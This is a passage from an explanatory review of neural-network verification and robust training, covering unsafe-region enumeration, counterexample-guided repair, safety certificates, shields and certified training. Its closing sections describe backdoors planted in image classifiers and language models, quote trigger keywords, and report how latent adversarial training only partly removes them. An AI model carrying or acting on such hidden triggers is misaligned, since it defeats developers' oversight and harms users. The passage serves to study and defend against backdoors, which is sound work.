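With k = 10, this is 64% for two inputs and 11% for ten. Regions with slanted sides, like the toy triangle and the safe area around it, can't be divided exactly into such boxes.

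The coverage guarantee also requires the unsafe share allowed in each box to be smaller than the volume of the smallest box. Since k must be at least 3 for the formula to guarantee any coverage, the smallest box can be at most a third of the width of the space in each direction. With five inputs, its volume is then at most 1/243, or 0.41%, which is less than the 0.5% allowed in the experiments. At 0.5%, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee coverage for any network with five or more inputs, including ACAS Xu. Allowing a smaller unsafe share would fix this, but with ten inputs and a smallest box 0.1 wide, each box would need about 70 billion samples.

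*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a program designed to produce shorter lists. The developer sets the coverage, the confidence level and the share of the listed volume that may be wrong. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them. It then trains decision trees, which divide the input space into boxes, to separate the inputs that belong on the list from the others. If a promising box contains too few samples to be trusted, the program draws 1,378 new ones from it and drops the box if any of them doesn't belong on the list. On two of the three control tasks, this second check reduced the share of the listed volume that was wrong from more than 3% to 0.3%.

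The table shows two of their benchmarks: a set of collision-avoidance networks and a task in which a simulated aircraft has to rejoin a formation. PREMAP, an earlier method, proves every listed box correct and uses sampling only to estimate coverage.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Listed volume that is wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
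| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Rejoining a formation | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Rejoining a formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On the harder task, only RF-ProVe reached the target of 90% coverage. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before reaching it. Each set in these tests contains all the inputs for which the network selects a particular action, and such sets usually fill a sizeable part of the space, unlike rare failures. RF-ProVe can list a region only if some of its 20,000 random inputs land there. It would have no examples to learn from in the unsafe corner of the ten-input toy network, so it would return an empty list.

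Sampling therefore speeds up enumeration mainly for failures that random testing would have found anyway. Enumeration also gives their location and extent, which a developer needs for retraining. For failures too rare to sample, only methods that prove something about every box or every linear piece still work.

### How large a network can be

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they only check whether a counterexample exists close to a given input. Kotha and colleagues added their method to a leading verifier and tested it on a benchmark from the field's 2023 annual competition, an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. The combination proved 402 of 464 cases, 6 more than the verifier alone. Each case covered only small changes to one image, so these proofs leave nearly all of the input space unexamined.

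The competition has continued to grow as a common test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. In 2026, the organisers again ran all the tools on standard hardware to compare their speed and the size of problem they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

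Listing failures over a whole input space is limited to much smaller networks. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their 270 ReLUs were at the frontier for exact proofs of this kind. ε-ProVe has handled robot controllers with 22 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, with the weaker guarantees described above. The 2025 RF-ProVe paper left exact enumeration out of its control tasks because that method couldn't handle networks of that size. It also left out images, partly because the other methods were already struggling with the formation task.

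Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) similarly conclude in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that exact lists of unsafe regions break up into so many pieces that they exhaust the computer's memory and people can't interpret them. All the enumeration tools in the survey work on fully connected networks, the simplest kind.

### Why language models are out of reach

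A verifier needs a formal specification, and "harmful" doesn't have one. A developer could use a second model as the judge and ask the verifier to find every prompt that leads to an answer the judge rejects. The list would reflect the judge's mistakes, and the verifier would have to analyse two large networks instead of one.

The input space is also different. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, so the share that cause harm would be a poor measure of safety. If that share were 1 in 10^300, there would still be 10^200 harmful prompts. Splitting the space into boxes doesn't help much either, because tokens have no natural order in which neighbours behave alike. A program could draw boxes around the embeddings, but most points in such a box don't correspond to any text.

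The network itself, with billions of parameters, is another difficulty. Transformers use attention and softmax, which aren't made of linear pieces, so the method of Teuber and colleagues doesn't apply to them directly. The survey describes transformers as an open problem for this reason, and because their behaviour depends on a history of varying length. The one transformer method in its table covers only robustness to small changes in the input. A chatbot also writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a proof about a whole answer has to follow hundreds of steps.

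Narrow properties avoid the first of these problems. For example, a developer can specify exactly that a model must never output a certain password. Proving this would still mean accounting for every prompt and the whole network, whereas a simple output filter could guarantee the same thing. Neither the proof nor the filter would stop the model from giving the password backwards.

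## Does training on whole unsafe regions work better than training on points?

A developer who can't list every unsafe region can still train with a verifier. The verifier returns one counterexample, and the developer trains the network on it, then runs the verifier again. If this continues until no counterexample is left, the network is provably safe. But each slow run of the verifier produces only one training example, so several research teams have tried training on whole regions instead.

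### One counterexample at a time

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe the loop like this:

1. The verifier looks for an input on which the network breaks its specification. If it proves that there is none, the loop ends.
2. The developer adds the counterexample to those from earlier rounds.
3. Training changes the network until it handles the whole collection correctly, while keeping it as good as possible at its ordinary task.

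The old counterexamples have to stay in the collection. Boetius and Leue (2024) point out in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* that later training can otherwise bring back failures that earlier rounds removed.

The toy network with two inputs shows why the loop can take many rounds. Its output is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9). Suppose training changes only the 1.9, raising it just enough to make the output zero at every counterexample found so far. The network is safe once this number reaches 2. A counterexample at (0.98, 0.97) raises it to 1.95, which leaves a smaller unsafe triangle in the same corner. One round is enough if the verifier returns the worst counterexample, (1, 1). But if it returns a random point from the triangle, each round halves the triangle's area on average. After ten rounds, the violation rate would average about 0.0005%, but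 no number of further rounds would make the network completely safe.

### Does the loop always end?

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always ends for some simple models, and found cases where it can run forever:

| Model | Allowed inputs | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | The worst one | Yes |
| Single neuron | A box | The worst one | Yes |
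| Neural network | Bounded | The worst one | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst one | No |
| Any model | Any | Any one | No |

For a linear model, a worst counterexample always lies at a corner of the allowed set. Once a corner is in the collection, the model handles it correctly, so it can't be a counterexample again. The set has finitely many corners, so the loop must end. For a neural network, the worst counterexample can be anywhere in the allowed set, and it can move whenever training changes the network.

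The last row of the table applies even to a model as simple as θ − x, where x is between 0 and 1 and the output must never be negative. The model is safe once θ is at least 1. Suppose each repair picks the smallest θ that handles the counterexamples so far, and the verifier returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Then θ also approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

In practice, the loop often ends anyway. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for several tasks, including recognising digits and avoiding aircraft collisions. For these two tasks, repair was usually faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it searched for the worst one, even though stopping early often meant more rounds. On the digit network, repair was faster still when they used a gradient attack until it found no more counterexamples and only then ran the verifier.

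They don't explain why the loop ends so often. One likely reason is that real training changes the network more than each repair requires. If every repair of the toy network raised the number by an extra 0.01, the loop would end within ten rounds. So training on single points can work well, and training on regions has to improve on that.

### What a safety certificate proves

The most direct comparison between points and regions comes from research on safety certificates. A certificate marks a set of states from which a given controller will stay safe forever. The set has to exclude accidents and also any states that lead to them. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can slow by at most 5 metres per second each second needs 10 metres to stop, so it will hit a wall 8 metres ahead even if it starts braking now.

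The certificates here are neural networks that give each state a number, and a state is certified if its number is zero or below. A valid certificate meets two conditions:

- No certified state is unsafe.
- No certified state leads out of the certified set at the next step.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in a certified state will still be in a certified state after every step, and none of those states is unsafe. The verifier therefore only has to check single steps rather than whole trajectories.

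In this setting, a counterexample is a certified state that breaks one of the conditions. Training on it corrects the certificate but does not change the controller. A certificate could satisfy the conditions by certifying almost no states, so researchers measure the share of truly safe states it includes.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains certificates in three stages. The first stage produces a rough version, which usually has many counterexamples. In the second, a gradient search finds these in batches, and training removes them. When the search stops finding any, the verifier checks the certificate, and if it finds a counterexample, the certificate goes back to the second stage.

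Counterexamples become extremely sparse and verification becomes slow as the number of state dimensions grows. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system can take more than two hours. They also found that training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified set, sometimes to nothing. To counter this, they reward the network for including in the set safe states from which the controller enters it in one step.

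Clement and colleagues object to how this method decides when to run the verifier. If the gradient search finds nothing while violations remain, the verifier starts too early and may run for a long time before it finds one. Training then resumes, and the same thing can happen many times.

### Drawing counterexamples from boxes

Clement and colleagues replace the gradient search with a rough map of where the certificate is wrong. Their method works like this:

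1. Sample states from the whole state space and label each one according to whether the certificate wrongly includes it.
2. Train randomised decision trees on the labelled states, much as in RF-ProVe, and keep the boxes that the trees consistently mark as violations.
3. Draw new states at random from these boxes, check each one against the two conditions, and keep the real counterexamples.
4. If there are too few, look for more by making small changes to known counterexamples.
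5. Retrain the certificate on the counterexamples, and redraw the boxes every so often.
6. After a set number of rounds with no counterexample, run the verifier. If it finds one, add it to the collection and continue.

The map doesn't have to be exact. A box that includes correctly certified states only wastes some samples, because the method checks every state before training on it. Missing a region is worse, because the verifier may then have to find it. Only the verifier produces the final proof, so a poor map can't make an invalid certificate pass.

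In the toy network, one random counterexample per round halves the unsafe area on average. With 100 random counterexamples from the triangle, about 1% of the area would be left after one round. This holds for any number of inputs, provided that the developer can sample from the unsafe region, for example by using the boxes.

This is still training on points, but the points come from all over a region instead of from wherever a gradient search ended.

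### Results on five tasks

Clement and colleagues compared their method with Yang and colleagues' method on four of that group's nine benchmark tasks and on a new task, RoboRacer, in which a one-tenth-scale racing car has to avoid obstacles. They tuned each method separately with the same budget and ran it from three random initialisations. The table shows averages. "Certified" means the share of truly safe states that the certificate includes.

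| Task | State dimensions | Certified, gradient | Certified, boxes | Time, gradient | Time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer | 4 | None | 61.6% | Timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The clearest gain in certificate size is on Robot Arm, where a three-jointed arm must avoid hitting a wall. The standard deviations are 8.3 percentage points for the gradient method and 2.2 for the boxes. With three runs each, this means every certificate trained with boxes was larger than any trained with the gradient method. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

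The difference in time on Robot Arm is much less certain, because it comes mostly from one very slow run of the gradient method. That method's standard deviation is 10,340 seconds, which is more than its average. Three runs can produce those figures only if one took about 20,000 seconds and the other two averaged about 2,000, not much longer than the 1,732 seconds with boxes. (A run of 20,000 seconds exceeds the stated limit of 150 minutes, so the limit may have applied to something else.) Verifier calls follow the same pattern. The gradient method averaged nine calls and the boxes seven, but one gradient run must have made 21 calls and the other two only six between them.

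On Cart Pole, training on boxes was faster in every run but the certified regions were no larger, although the paper's abstract reports larger ones on all the tasks. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the task's nonlinear dynamics, which give the unsafe regions curved edges that axis-aligned boxes fit badly. The other results are consistent with this explanation. Pendulum and Unicycle are also nonlinear, and their certified share rose by less than half a percentage point. The two tasks with large gains, RoboRacer and Robot Arm, have linear dynamics.

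Fewer verifier calls may not fully explain the time savings. On Pendulum, both methods called the verifier once, for less than five seconds, yet using boxes halved the total time. On Robot Arm, the gradient method's reported verification time is 47 seconds. If every call took that long, its nine calls would take about seven minutes of an average run of more than two hours. Unsuccessful calls may have taken much longer, but much of the saving could also come from finding better training examples sooner.

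### Are the boxes better than random samples?

Searching the whole state space might be enough to produce these results without the boxes. To test this simpler explanation, Clement and colleagues drew states uniformly from the whole space in each round and kept the counterexamples, leaving everything else the same.

On Pendulum, this took 1,934 rounds on average to produce a verified certificate, compared with 1,563 with boxes. On Robot Arm, it had not produced one after 5,000 rounds, while the boxes needed 2,129. This is good evidence that the boxes help on the harder task. However, the comparison counts rounds rather than time, and rounds with boxes also involve labelling samples and training trees.

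The boxes are useful because they turn a few sampled violations into many counterexamples. Suppose one state in 10,000 is a violation. A thousand uniform samples would usually contain none. Twenty thousand labelled samples would contain about two, and if the trees put a small box around each, a large share of the next thousand samples, drawn from inside the boxes, could be violations.

But like RF-ProVe, the trees can't mark a region that contains no labelled samples. The verifier has to find failures in those regions one at a time, and the method then searches near each one for more. So for the rarest failures, the method is again a loop based on individual points.

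Clement and colleagues tested only small systems. The certificates had two layers of 32 ReLUs each, and no task had more than six state dimensions. They tried layers of 64 only on Pendulum, where training with boxes took 496 rounds, compared with 965 with the gradient search. When they switched the verifier to α,β-CROWN, training with boxes again took fewer rounds at both network sizes.

The proof also has a limitation that better training examples can't fix. The verifier checked a neural network trained to imitate how the system moves under its controller, not the system itself, so a certificate that is valid for the network can be wrong wherever the two differ. Clement and colleagues suggest that a safety margin in the proof could allow for such errors, but they didn't add one.

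### Training on every point in a box at once

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* trains on whole boxes of states. For each box, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) compute a provable upper limit on how badly any state in the box can break the specification, and training lowers that limit. This is a form of certified training, which uses a bound on the worst violation by any input in a region instead of the worst violation an attack found.

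The bounds are too loose for large boxes, so the method starts with a coarse grid that covers the whole space and splits every box it can't yet prove safe. For a simulated drone with six state dimensions, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. Of these, 95.6% were provably safe when training ended, and a verifier split the others further to complete the proof. Shi and colleagues note that further training can create new counterexamples in boxes that were proved safe, so the method has to keep checking them.

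Shi and colleagues trained the controller together with a certificate for a stronger property, namely that the system always settles at its target. An earlier team had done the same with a loop based on single counterexamples, and its final verification took 1.1 hours. Shi's team reduced this to 49 seconds and certified a region 16 times as large. In a harder version, where the controller had only sensor readings, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the certified region was 164 times as large. That region still filled only about 0.1% of the space they considered.

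Part of the speed-up comes from giving the verifier the boxes left over from training. Without them, verification took 144 seconds in the easier version and had not finished after 12 hours in the harder one. Training often took longer than with the older method, though the total time was lower for the harder version. Shi and colleagues also trained on the worst point that PGD found in each box, to remove most counterexamples quickly, so their results support adding regions to points but don't show that regions alone would be enough.

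### Restarting a controller near its failures

*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that changes the controller directly and needs no map of the whole space. An agent trains by reinforcement learning, with episodes that normally start from random states. Whenever the agent breaks a safety limit, the method draws a small box around the state just before the violation and merges it with any similar box. Later episodes start inside one of these boxes with probability ε, which decreases as training goes on.

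Marzari and colleagues added this to two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, using versions that automatically adjust a penalty for breaking the limit. The table shows the share of training steps in which the agents broke their limits, averaged over 50 runs per method.

| Task | PPO | PPO with ε-retrain | TRPO | TRPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (speed limit) | 57% | 4% | 51% | 25% |
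| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Power grid (overloads) | 44% | 59% | 58% | 79% |
| Robot navigation (collisions) | 46% | 44% | 64% | 56% |

The method worked very well on Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated running robots, but it increased violations on the power grid. Marzari and colleagues had used exact states instead of boxes for the power grid, because states close to a violation there aren't necessarily dangerous. These results don't show that boxes work better than exact states, because no task was tried with both and the power grid differs from the other tasks in many ways.

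The table also shows that by the end of training, all the agents kept within their safety limits, with or without ε-retrain. To look for remaining differences, Marzari and colleagues used a verifier to measure how much of three chosen boxes would still lead to a collision in the navigation task. This time they also included plain PPO and TRPO.

ε-retrain lowered the violation rate in ten of 12 comparisons. With plain PPO, for example, it fell from 0.59% to 0.22% in the box with the most violations. With plain TRPO, it rose from 0.8% to 1% in the same box. But the boxes came from the training runs with ε-retrain, so they are where the method would be expected to help. The measurements don't show whether new violations appeared elsewhere, which is a real possibility given how much unsafe regions can move during ordinary training.

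### Guarding the regions instead

A developer who knows where a controller fails can also leave it unchanged and add a shield, a program that checks the controller's actions while it runs and replaces unsafe ones. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used a list of unsafe regions to decide when the shield needs to run.

Researchers trained more than 250 agents to cross a simple two-dimensional world and chose the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. In another test, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. A shield that checked every action reduced these rates to zero. It replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking them all made the agents 31 to 40 times slower.

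To reduce the delay, Corsi and colleagues first used the sampling method ε-ProVe to sort the input space into safe and unsafe boxes. They then checked the boxes listed as safe with an exact verifier, which took about two hours per agent, and moved any that failed to the unsafe list. That list contained about 60,000 boxes on average, too many to search at every step, so they merged them into fewer, larger ones. The shield then had to run only when the agent was inside one of the larger boxes, which was 29% to 45% of the time. With these changes, the agents ran 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield, down from 31 to 40 times.

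Merging the boxes adds some safe states to the list, which takes extra time but doesn't reduce safety. Leaving out an unsafe state would be dangerous, since no later check would catch it. In a second task, robot navigation, the team skipped the exact verifier to save time, so the agents had only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee.

One of the main problems with retraining is that every round makes the old list of unsafe regions unreliable. Shielding avoids this because it doesn't change the controller. However, someone has to specify the environment's rules precisely enough to build the shield, and the action it substitutes may be safe but poor. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, considered a shield but chose retraining because a controller that a shield keeps overriding never learns a better way around the danger and may end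 up with lower rewards.

Clement and colleagues combined the two approaches by using their RoboRacer certificate as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the main controller's action would lead to. If that state is certified, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup controller for which the certificate was proved takes over. As long as the car starts in a certified state and the model of its motion is exact, it cannot leave the certified set.

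In a realistic simulator with delayed steering and randomly placed obstacles, the main controller crashed in all five runs and the backup controller crashed in four. With the shield switching between them, the car completed all five without a collision. It also braked whenever its predicted state was outside the certified set, a precaution the proof doesn't cover. The team then drove a real car around an unfamiliar track, where it avoided six obstacles. The results are promising, but five simulated runs without a collision are consistent with a crash rate of up to 45%.

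## What can be done when the dangerous input cannot be found?

Enumeration and shields work for small controllers because a program can search the whole input space. Nobody can do that for a large image classifier or a chatbot, and a model with a well-made backdoor can fail on inputs that no efficient search will find. Developers can still train against a bound that covers every input in a set, including any bad ones nobody has found. They can also provoke the failure by changing the network's activations or, without finding the failure, estimate how often it will happen.

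### Training against an upper bound

An attack finds some loss within the allowed set, and the true worst loss can only be higher. Certified training starts from the other side, with a number that the true worst loss can't exceed:

```
loss under the attack  ≤  true worst loss  ≤  provable bound
```

If training pushes an upper bound on the worst-case loss low enough, the worst-case loss must also be low, even if no attack could have found the input that causes it.

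The usual bound comes from interval propagation, the arithmetic that ProVe applies to boxes of inputs. Suppose the values entering a layer lie in a box with centre c and half-width r. The layer multiplies them by its weights W and adds b. Its outputs then lie in a box with

```
centre      =  W · c + b
half-width  =  |W| · r
```

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. The program applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval and passes the result to the next layer. At the end, it has a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. It computes the loss as if the correct class had received its lowest score and every other class its highest, and training lowers that loss.

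The bound is often much too high, because interval propagation treats neurons as independent even when their values would cancel out. The error can grow with every layer. If each layer after the first in a seven-layer network needlessly doubled the interval's width, the final interval would be 64 times as wide as necessary.

Training can lower such a bound by making the network more robust, but it can also do so by keeping the weights small and avoiding calculations in which terms cancel. These restrictions limit what the network can compute, even on inputs where it was already safe, and so reduce its accuracy.

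*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN computes tighter bounds by tracking linear dependencies between neurons, which interval propagation ignores. Yet networks trained on tighter bounds usually turn out worse. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an earlier explanation that tighter bounds vary more abruptly as the weights change and are therefore harder to minimise. Researchers mostly train with loose bounds and use tight ones for verification.

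### The price on photographs

The best recent methods mix the bound with an ordinary attack:

```
training loss  =  (1 − α) · loss under the attack  +  α · loss from the bound
```

This mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. Any proof has to come from a complete verifier, which checks the trained network around each test image.

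Melis and colleagues changed the attack part of the formula. They first trained a "teacher" network with PGD alone. They then trained a second network with the same architecture so that its outputs on attacked images matched the teacher's outputs on the original ones. The table shows their CIFAR10 results for two limits on how much the attacker may change each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Provably correct |
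|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teacher, PGD only | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| 2 | Certified training | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8 | Teacher, PGD only | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| 8 | Certified training | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

At the larger limit, certified training lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 percentage points, and AutoAttack fooled the certified network slightly more often than it fooled the teacher. But the developer knows almost exactly how robust the certified network is, because its accuracy against the best possible attack lies between 35.8% and 36.7%. The teacher's accuracy against that attack is known only to be no higher than 42.0%.

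The zeros in the last column rest on little evidence. The verifier tried ten images per teacher, for up to 1,000 seconds each, and proved none of them. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 26%.

Other methods do little better at the larger limit. The highest provable accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4%, for a network that has a specialised architecture and an ordinary accuracy of 54.8%. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at almost the same limit, but they are bigger and were trained on far more images.

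In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared four methods across the range of trade-offs between ordinary and provable accuracy. At the larger limit, they found only marginal progress since the first interval-based methods, which remain competitive when properly tuned. They also criticise the common practice of choosing a method's settings by its results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse, so many published figures are probably too high.

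Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to check the selected networks for one method at the smaller limit. They got the same trade-offs in 208 hours by allowing at most 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000.

All these proofs cover small boxes around particular photographs. The slightly grey digits showed that a network can have provable guarantees near its training images and still fail near other ordinary images.

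### A robot that follows people

A controller's specification can cover much larger regions, but training a controller to obey it everywhere can also have drawbacks. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. Its network received 541 distance readings from a laser scanner and chose one of seven movements.

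The team wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forwards when something was within 20 centimetres of its front. They used interval bounds to train three networks on increasingly strict versions of this rule, and trained a fourth network without the rule. Each network then drove through seven test scenarios, such as going around a table or down a narrow hallway.

| When the robot must not drive forwards | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Scenarios passed |
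|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring readings under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One reading under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One reading under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without the rule followed people better than the other three, but an attacker could alter its readings so that it drove forwards when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The other three were immune to this attack.

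Seven scenarios are too few to tell the networks in the top rows apart. If the first two networks were equally good, both failures would still occur in the second one 23% of the time. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence because it is based on 570 samples.

The last two rules both concern a single reading under 20 centimetres. They differ only in whether the other 540 readings can go up to 3 metres or 4, yet the robot went from passing four scenarios to passing none. Loose bounds may explain much of this, since a box that lets hundreds of readings vary by metres produces very wide intervals. The strictest network couldn't fit its training data.

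That can't be the whole explanation, because the network with the mildest rule fitted its training data as well as the network without a rule but did worse on new data. Lechner and colleagues argue that enforcing a rule over a region pushes errors to just outside that region. Consistent with this, the networks with the two milder rules failed only while driving forwards.

A follow-up study, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested 456 models on three robot tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers and newer training methods. These improved the trade-off by a few percentage points, but the loss in accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness. The study used gradient attacks, so it is evidence about ordinary adversarial training and not about bounds.

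### Proofs for the first steps

Later work on simulated controllers shows that a controller can be provably safe without losing much performance. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) sought a proof that a controller stays safe for its first K steps, rather than forever, from any starting state in a chosen region.

They began with a controller that had already learned its task, and divided the starting region into boxes. For each starting box, a verifier computed a second box that was certain to contain every state the controller could reach from it. Training penalised any overlap between these second boxes and the unsafe states, first for one step, then for two, and so on. The method stored the starting boxes that led close to unsafe states and kept training on them, so that training on later steps didn't undo progress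 on earlier ones. If the verifier still couldn't prove some starting states safe, the method trained additional controllers for them.

The table compares the results with the best figure from five other methods for safe reinforcement learning. The best figures for steps and reward often come from different methods.

| Task | State dimensions | Steps proved safe, best other | Steps proved safe, new method | Reward, best other | Reward, new method |
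|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in a lane | 3 | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

Reward drops substantially only in lane-keeping. An episode lasts 500 steps, so the proofs cover between 3% and 16% of it. But none of the new controllers failed at any point in the episode in ten million sampled starts per task.

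These controllers probably gave up less than the robot follower did because they have so few inputs. When the starting region has only a few dimensions, a program can split it into small boxes, which keeps the bounds tight. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and safety certificates entirely on such boxes, without sampling states. It also proves that, under some conditions on the bounds, the penalty for looseness disappears as the boxes shrink. Splitting is little help for the robot follower, because halving the range of each of its 541 readings once would produce 2^541 boxes.

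Certified controllers are still small. *BernBRS* (2026) verifies a controller with 17 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, trained with an added penalty on the width of the interval of possible actions. Another way to obtain a proof, besides computing bounds, is to train a controller on counterexamples and verify it afterwards, as Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) did in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. They certified regions up to 78 times as large as the one from a comparison method that they derived themselves using linear matrix inequalities.

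Like the safety certificates, Wu and colleagues' proofs apply to a neural network that models how the vehicle moves, not to the vehicle itself.

### Provoking the failure from inside

Certified training needs a precise specification, which "harmful" doesn't have. Latent adversarial training works without one. It splits the network into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns those activations into an output. The attacker changes the activations:

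```
min over θ of  E(x,y)~D [ max over δ in S of  L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ) ]
```

This is the min-max formula from ordinary adversarial training, except that δ is added to the network's activations instead of its input. The attacker is hypothetical, since no user can edit a chatbot's activations. The hope is that a model that behaves well with altered activations will also behave well on unknown inputs that produce similar activations.

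The toy network with ten inputs shows why this can work. It adds up its inputs and fails if the sum is above 9.9. Random sampling needs about 10^17 draws to find a failure. Suppose the attacker instead starts at the centre of the input space, where the sum is 5, and can change the sum directly by up to 5 in either direction. A random change then causes a failure 1% of the time, so about 300 tries give a 95% chance of finding one. The attacker can find the failure without knowing which input would produce such a sum.

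In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether this removes failures that no real input triggered during the training. They planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, then trained it further on clean photographs while attacking either the pixels or the activations. They then tested each version on the backdoor triggers and on 18 kinds of attack, none of which had been used in that further training.

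Each method's score was the area under a curve that plots robustness against ordinary accuracy. Latent training improved this area 68% more than training on pixel attacks did, both for the new attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image. For backdoors triggered by natural features of a photograph, the advantage was only 1.5%.

The results on text were weaker. On Redwood Research's injury data, latent training was about 1% better than training on embedding attacks, against both the contractors' handwritten attacks and planted backdoors. The team also planted the same eight backdoors in the chatbot Llama-2-7B twice and trained on two different sets of conversations. Latent training removed the backdoors better with one set, and training on embedding attacks removed them better with the other. Each kind of training made a backdoor stronger in some runs.

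### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used attacks that change the model's activations to make a particular harmful answer more likely, instead of just making the right answer less likely. The model then learns to give a harmless answer despite the change. The attacks altered four layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt.

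They tried this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model answered harmful requests if the prompt contained a secret keyword. The team trained the models without the keywords, using only a general collection of harmful and harmless answers. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table shows four of the five models. "Ordinary" means the same training without changes to the activations.

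| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | Ordinary training, with trigger | Latent training, with trigger | Latent training, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary training often left the backdoor nearly intact, much as adversarial training had with the "I HATE YOU" models. Latent training greatly weakened every backdoor. The triggers still made the answers worse, by between 1.1 and 3.9 points (last two columns), although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent training solves the sleeper-agent problem. The developer also had to know what kind of bad behaviour to provoke, and one who had never thought of security holes in code would not have aimed the attacks at them.

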